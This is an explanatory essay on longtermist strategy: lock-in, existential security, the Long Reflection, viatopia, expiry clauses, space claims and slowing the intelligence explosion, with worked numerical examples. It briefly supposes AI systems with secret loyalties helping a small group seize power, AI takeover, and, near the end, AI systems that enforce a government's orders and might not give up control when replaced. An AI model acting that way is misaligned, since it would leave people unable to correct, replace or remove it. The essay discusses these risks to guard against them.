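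Permanent mistakes could also greatly reduce the value of the future. MacAskill's introduction to his *Better Futures* essays for Forethought suggests that humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation will probably achieve less than a tenth of what it could. A society that locked in its institutions immediately might therefore protect a future worth only 10, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. If it instead waited 22 centuries before making itself secure, at a risk of 1 per cent per century, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of surviving the wait. Waiting would then be worthwhile if it raised the value of the future above 12.5.

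### Securing survival but not values

A compromise is to make catastrophe permanently unlikely and leave most other questions to argument, voting and reflection. Ord proposes a version with three phases in *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes at length. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. It then spends a long time working out what it wants, which Ord calls the Long Reflection. It tries to achieve its full potential only after that.

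To reach existential security, people have to survive the dangers of the next few decades, which Ord calls preserving humanity's potential. They also have to protect that potential by building lasting safeguards against later dangers. Ord compares these two tasks to fighting the latest fire and then making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. Preventing an AI takeover would preserve humanity's potential, but a civilisation that did nothing more could still be ruined later.

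Humanity can have a good chance of never suffering a catastrophe even if the risk never reaches zero, as long as it keeps falling fast enough. In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1 per cent per century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent, and so on. These risks add up to 10 per cent, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is just over 90 per cent. If the risk fell by only a hundredth each century, the sum would be 100 per cent and the chance would be about 37 per cent. Ord therefore recommends a strict risk budget for the whole future, which each generation would have to use very carefully.

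Proposals for how long the reflection should last range from centuries to millions of years, according to EA Forum's *Long reflection*. MacAskill once imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, a tiny part of a future lasting billions of years. But with a 1 per cent risk per century of being cut short, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of finishing. For a 99 per cent chance, they would need to reduce the risk to about one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million if the reflection lasted a million years.

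Critics doubt that people could make themselves this safe without first making the decisions they were supposed to reflect on. Examples given on the EA Forum are decisions about space settlement, global governance and cognitive enhancement. If protection against engineered pandemics required a world government, people would have to design one before they had worked out what sort of society they wanted.

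MacAskill now uses a broader idea, viatopia, which he defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what they want to do with their life can still know that a good education will help. Similarly, he thinks we can identify things that would help a society whatever it eventually aimed for, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars, and very low catastrophic risk. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take, but nothing on this list requires people to stop building and trading while they debate what to aim for.

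MacAskill also wants a viatopia to keep a wide variety of futures possible and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. Someone has to decide which structures to protect, and one candidate is the institution described in *AGI and Lock-in*, which can change only through endorsed routes such as voting. The paper argues that many stable states are possible today, so the bad ones can become permanently unlikely only if something has already stabilised. For example, a society can't be permanently protected against a dictator unless some of its features are permanent.

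Even this much stability would settle some contested questions. A constitution that leaves decisions to voters has to specify who can vote, including whether every copy of a digital mind gets a vote. The founders would have to set these rules, or at least a procedure for changing them, before they could leave anything else open.

A rough comparison shows what the compromise might gain. Suppose that a society that locks everything in at once is equally likely to get a mediocre future worth 20 or an excellent one worth 100. Suppose also that a mediocre society that could still change would have an even chance of becoming excellent. Keeping change possible would then raise the average from 60 to 80. The chances of avoiding a later catastrophe are only illustrative.

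| Arrangement | Chance of avoiding a later catastrophe | Average value if avoided | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything open | 40% | 80 | 32 |
| Everything fixed at once | 99% | 60 | 59 |
| Survival secured, values open | 90% | 80 | 72 |

The compromise is better than making everything permanent if it leaves more than about a 74 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. But these figures hold only if change never makes things worse. If an excellent society were as likely to become mediocre as a mediocre one was to become excellent, the average would fall back to 60, and staying open would add danger with no benefit. The case for openness therefore depends on people being more likely to correct mistakes than to make new ones.

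### What could people do to keep their options open?

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill describes several ways to delay decisions that could commit civilisation to one path. He warns that he has not examined them deeply and that many of his ideas may be misguided or even harmful.

Preventing autocracy would keep the widest range of choices open, since an autocrat could make all the later decisions alone. MacAskill draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems might be loyal to a leader instead of an institution or have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a few people might have sole access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They could also buy military AI from several suppliers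 and limit what even senior executives can do with their companies' models. Communication tools that are hard to censor could help people resist existing autocracies.

Some of these measures could make other dangers worse. Tools that hide dissidents from a dictator would also hide terrorists building a bioweapon. MacAskill also considers speeding up AI development in democracies and restricting exports to autocracies, but accepts that these steps could intensify an international arms race. If one democracy won the race, it might become autocratic once its government no longer needed human workers or soldiers.

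MacAskill would also like major new laws and institutions to include reauthorisation clauses, so that they expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project.

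MacAskill suggests that a law could expire, unless renewed, after society had done a certain amount of computation instead of after a set number of calendar years. If AI systems thought 100 times as fast as people, a law that lasted 20 calendar years would be in force for the equivalent of 2,000 years of human thinking.

Explicitly temporary commitments are most useful where people know they lack the wisdom to decide, as with AI rights and the use of space. The main objection is that a body with temporary powers can use them to secure their renewal, as in lock-in escape velocity. Expiry dates also weaken good rules. If a ban on a catastrophic weapon had a 99 per cent chance of renewal at each review, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 reviews. Expiry dates therefore make more sense for decisions about how to use the future than for the safeguards that protect it.

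The effect of an expiry clause also depends on what happens if nobody renews the rule. Suppose a treaty bans claiming stars, but once it expires they go to whoever arrives first. A country that expected to arrive first would only have to block the renewal.

A temporary ban on claiming space resources would leave later generations free to decide who should own them. It could cover the solar system, the stars beyond it or both, and it could start automatically once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's. MacAskill thinks even small changes to new laws might matter a great deal later, such as a clause making claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause might meet little opposition today, because the people responsible for space policy seem to consider very rapid expansion extremely unlikely in the next few decades.

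But a ban could reward whoever breaks it. A Forethought podcast discusses several advantages of being first to industrialise the solar system, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from experience, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Each could help a country that broke the ban to extend its lead. Delay might also make a fair agreement harder to reach, since countries might agree more readily on how to share the stars while none of them knows who will get there first. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi allow that it might sometimes be better to make an irreversible decision sooner.

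Slowing the intelligence explosion would delay many of these decisions at once. Governments could keep humans involved in AI research, require safety tests for AI systems that develop other AI systems, or limit how many chips and power stations each country builds in a year. MacAskill thinks American and Chinese leaders would want to avoid an economy that doubled every six months, because such rapid change could threaten their power. But each government might fear that the other would secretly speed up. He replies that neither could hide this for long, so they would be in a repeated game where each could punish the other for cheating.

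A simple example shows when that would work. Suppose that in each round, each of two countries gets 3 if both go slowly, 1 if both race, and 5 if it races while the other goes slowly. After each round, there is a 90 per cent chance of another. If both always go slowly, each can expect 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. A country that cheats once and then faces a rival that always races can expect 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. But suppose cheating also gives it a chance *q* of starting the next round with permanent dominance, worth 100, instead of a continuing race worth 10. Cheating is then worth 14 + 81*q*, which is more than 30 if *q* is above about 20 per cent. Agreements to go slowly are therefore most fragile in the fastest part of the explosion, when a short lead could be decisive.

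A country or coalition that was far ahead could slow down with less risk. MacAskill warns that such a lead could leave one extremely powerful entity in charge, so he prefers arrangements that divide power among several companies or democratic countries. Regulation can put responsible countries at a disadvantage if only some countries require safety tests or make companies pay AI systems for their work, because rivals elsewhere would avoid the cost.

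### Could caution itself become a permanent loss?

Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation covers futures in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A permanent ban on advanced AI might cause this, because people without AI might never settle other stars or protect themselves from every natural disaster. Suppose a pause cuts the risk of takeover from 20 to 15 per cent but creates a 2 per cent chance that nobody ever develops advanced AI. If stagnation would be about as bad for the long-run future as takeover, the pause lowers the total risk by 3 percentage points, but it would raise the total by 3 points if the chance of stagnation were 8 per cent.

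Stagnation is usually easier to reverse than a takeover, because people who regret a ban can lift it. The harm from a long delay then depends on what else could go wrong in the meantime. If natural disasters were the only danger, a delay of 1,000 years would carry a 0.1 per cent risk, based on Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century. If the total risk were 1 per cent per century, the risk over the same period would be nearly 10 per cent.

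Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, warns that people might never lift the restrictions of a long reflection. He argues that ordinary choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, so preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear wars and pandemics. People might come to see a static world as ideal, and the reflection could continue forever if any small group could veto its end. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* similarly argues that Bostrom's idea of using a global government to guard against dangerous inventions would probably increase existential risk overall.

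Commenters on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* disagreed about whether such a pause could last. One doubted that people would fund research on Alzheimer's disease but accept a ban on living past 120 until philosophers had decided whether living that long was a good idea. Others pointed out that technology had barely changed for long periods of human history, and that many people dislike change. Both views may be right, since people could welcome longer lives and still oppose a new political system.

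A pause might also make people worse at thinking. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a forum user called Larks argues that war, trade and engineering reward people for understanding the world. Without growth or competition, ideas might spread because they were enjoyable to believe or useful for attacking opponents. MacAskill has suggested letting people move freely between societies as one safeguard, because their choices would give some evidence of where life was better. Larks replies that MacAskill also wants to stop any country from becoming too powerful, which might mean closing the most attractive ones to migrants.

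Larks concludes that reflection should happen alongside economic growth and space settlement instead of before them. This would keep people in touch with practical problems, but they might divide up the stars before they had worked out how to use them. Allowing growth within the solar system while delaying claims beyond it might keep that benefit and avoid that risk for a while. *The Long (Self-)Correction* raises a deeper worry that more time to think may not be enough because humans aren't safe builders or overseers of powerful AI.

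### How much of the asymmetry would remain?

A society that secured its survival but left its values open to change would remove much of the difference in permanence between bad and good outcomes. Its survival and its protections for voters and dissenters could be as permanent as extinction would have been. Particular laws could still change, but some might last because each generation chose to keep them.

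How much of the asymmetry remained would depend on how good the safeguards were. In the three-state model, cutting today's risk by one percentage point would add 0.9 points to the chance of lasting security if the safeguards left a total later risk of 10 per cent, but only 0.4 points if they left a risk of 60 per cent. People today could also do lasting good by helping to design the safeguards well, which step 3 of the argument leaves out. But a badly designed safeguard could do lasting harm, so they would have reason to make permanent only what safety required.

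### Which arrangements are really reversible?

In the discussion of Hanson's argument, a commenter suggested that a long reflection could allow changes that were extremely hard to reverse, as long as they were reversible in principle. Another replied that if any amount of difficulty is allowed, perhaps nothing except total extinction is irreversible. A useful test must therefore depend on how likely people are to reverse a change.

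The definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on what a very well-informed observer would predict, so it can apply to an arrangement that its founders called temporary. Suppose a world government needs renewal every 20 years, and the real chance that it isn't renewed is one in 1,000 each time. It would last 20,000 years on average.

People could estimate that chance by asking who would have to agree to end the arrangement, and whether they could end it without help from those who benefit from it. If the same AI systems counted the votes and enforced the government's orders, voters could remove the government only if those systems cooperated. An incumbent's departure after losing an election is better evidence that a government can be removed than an election law is. A society could get similar evidence about its AI systems by occasionally replacing one that held real power and checking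 whether it gave up control.

A reversible rule can also have irreversible effects. Forethought's test for persistent path-dependence is whether an effect will last for a meaningful share of civilisation's future, and it can apply to what people do under a rule as well as to the rule itself. Suppose a government issued a 20-year licence to settle other stars, and a company immediately launched a probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light. When the licence expired, the probe would be 19.8 light-years away, and a signal ordering it to turn back would take almost 2,000 years to catch it. The probe would reach any destination less than about 2,000 light-years away before the signal caught it.
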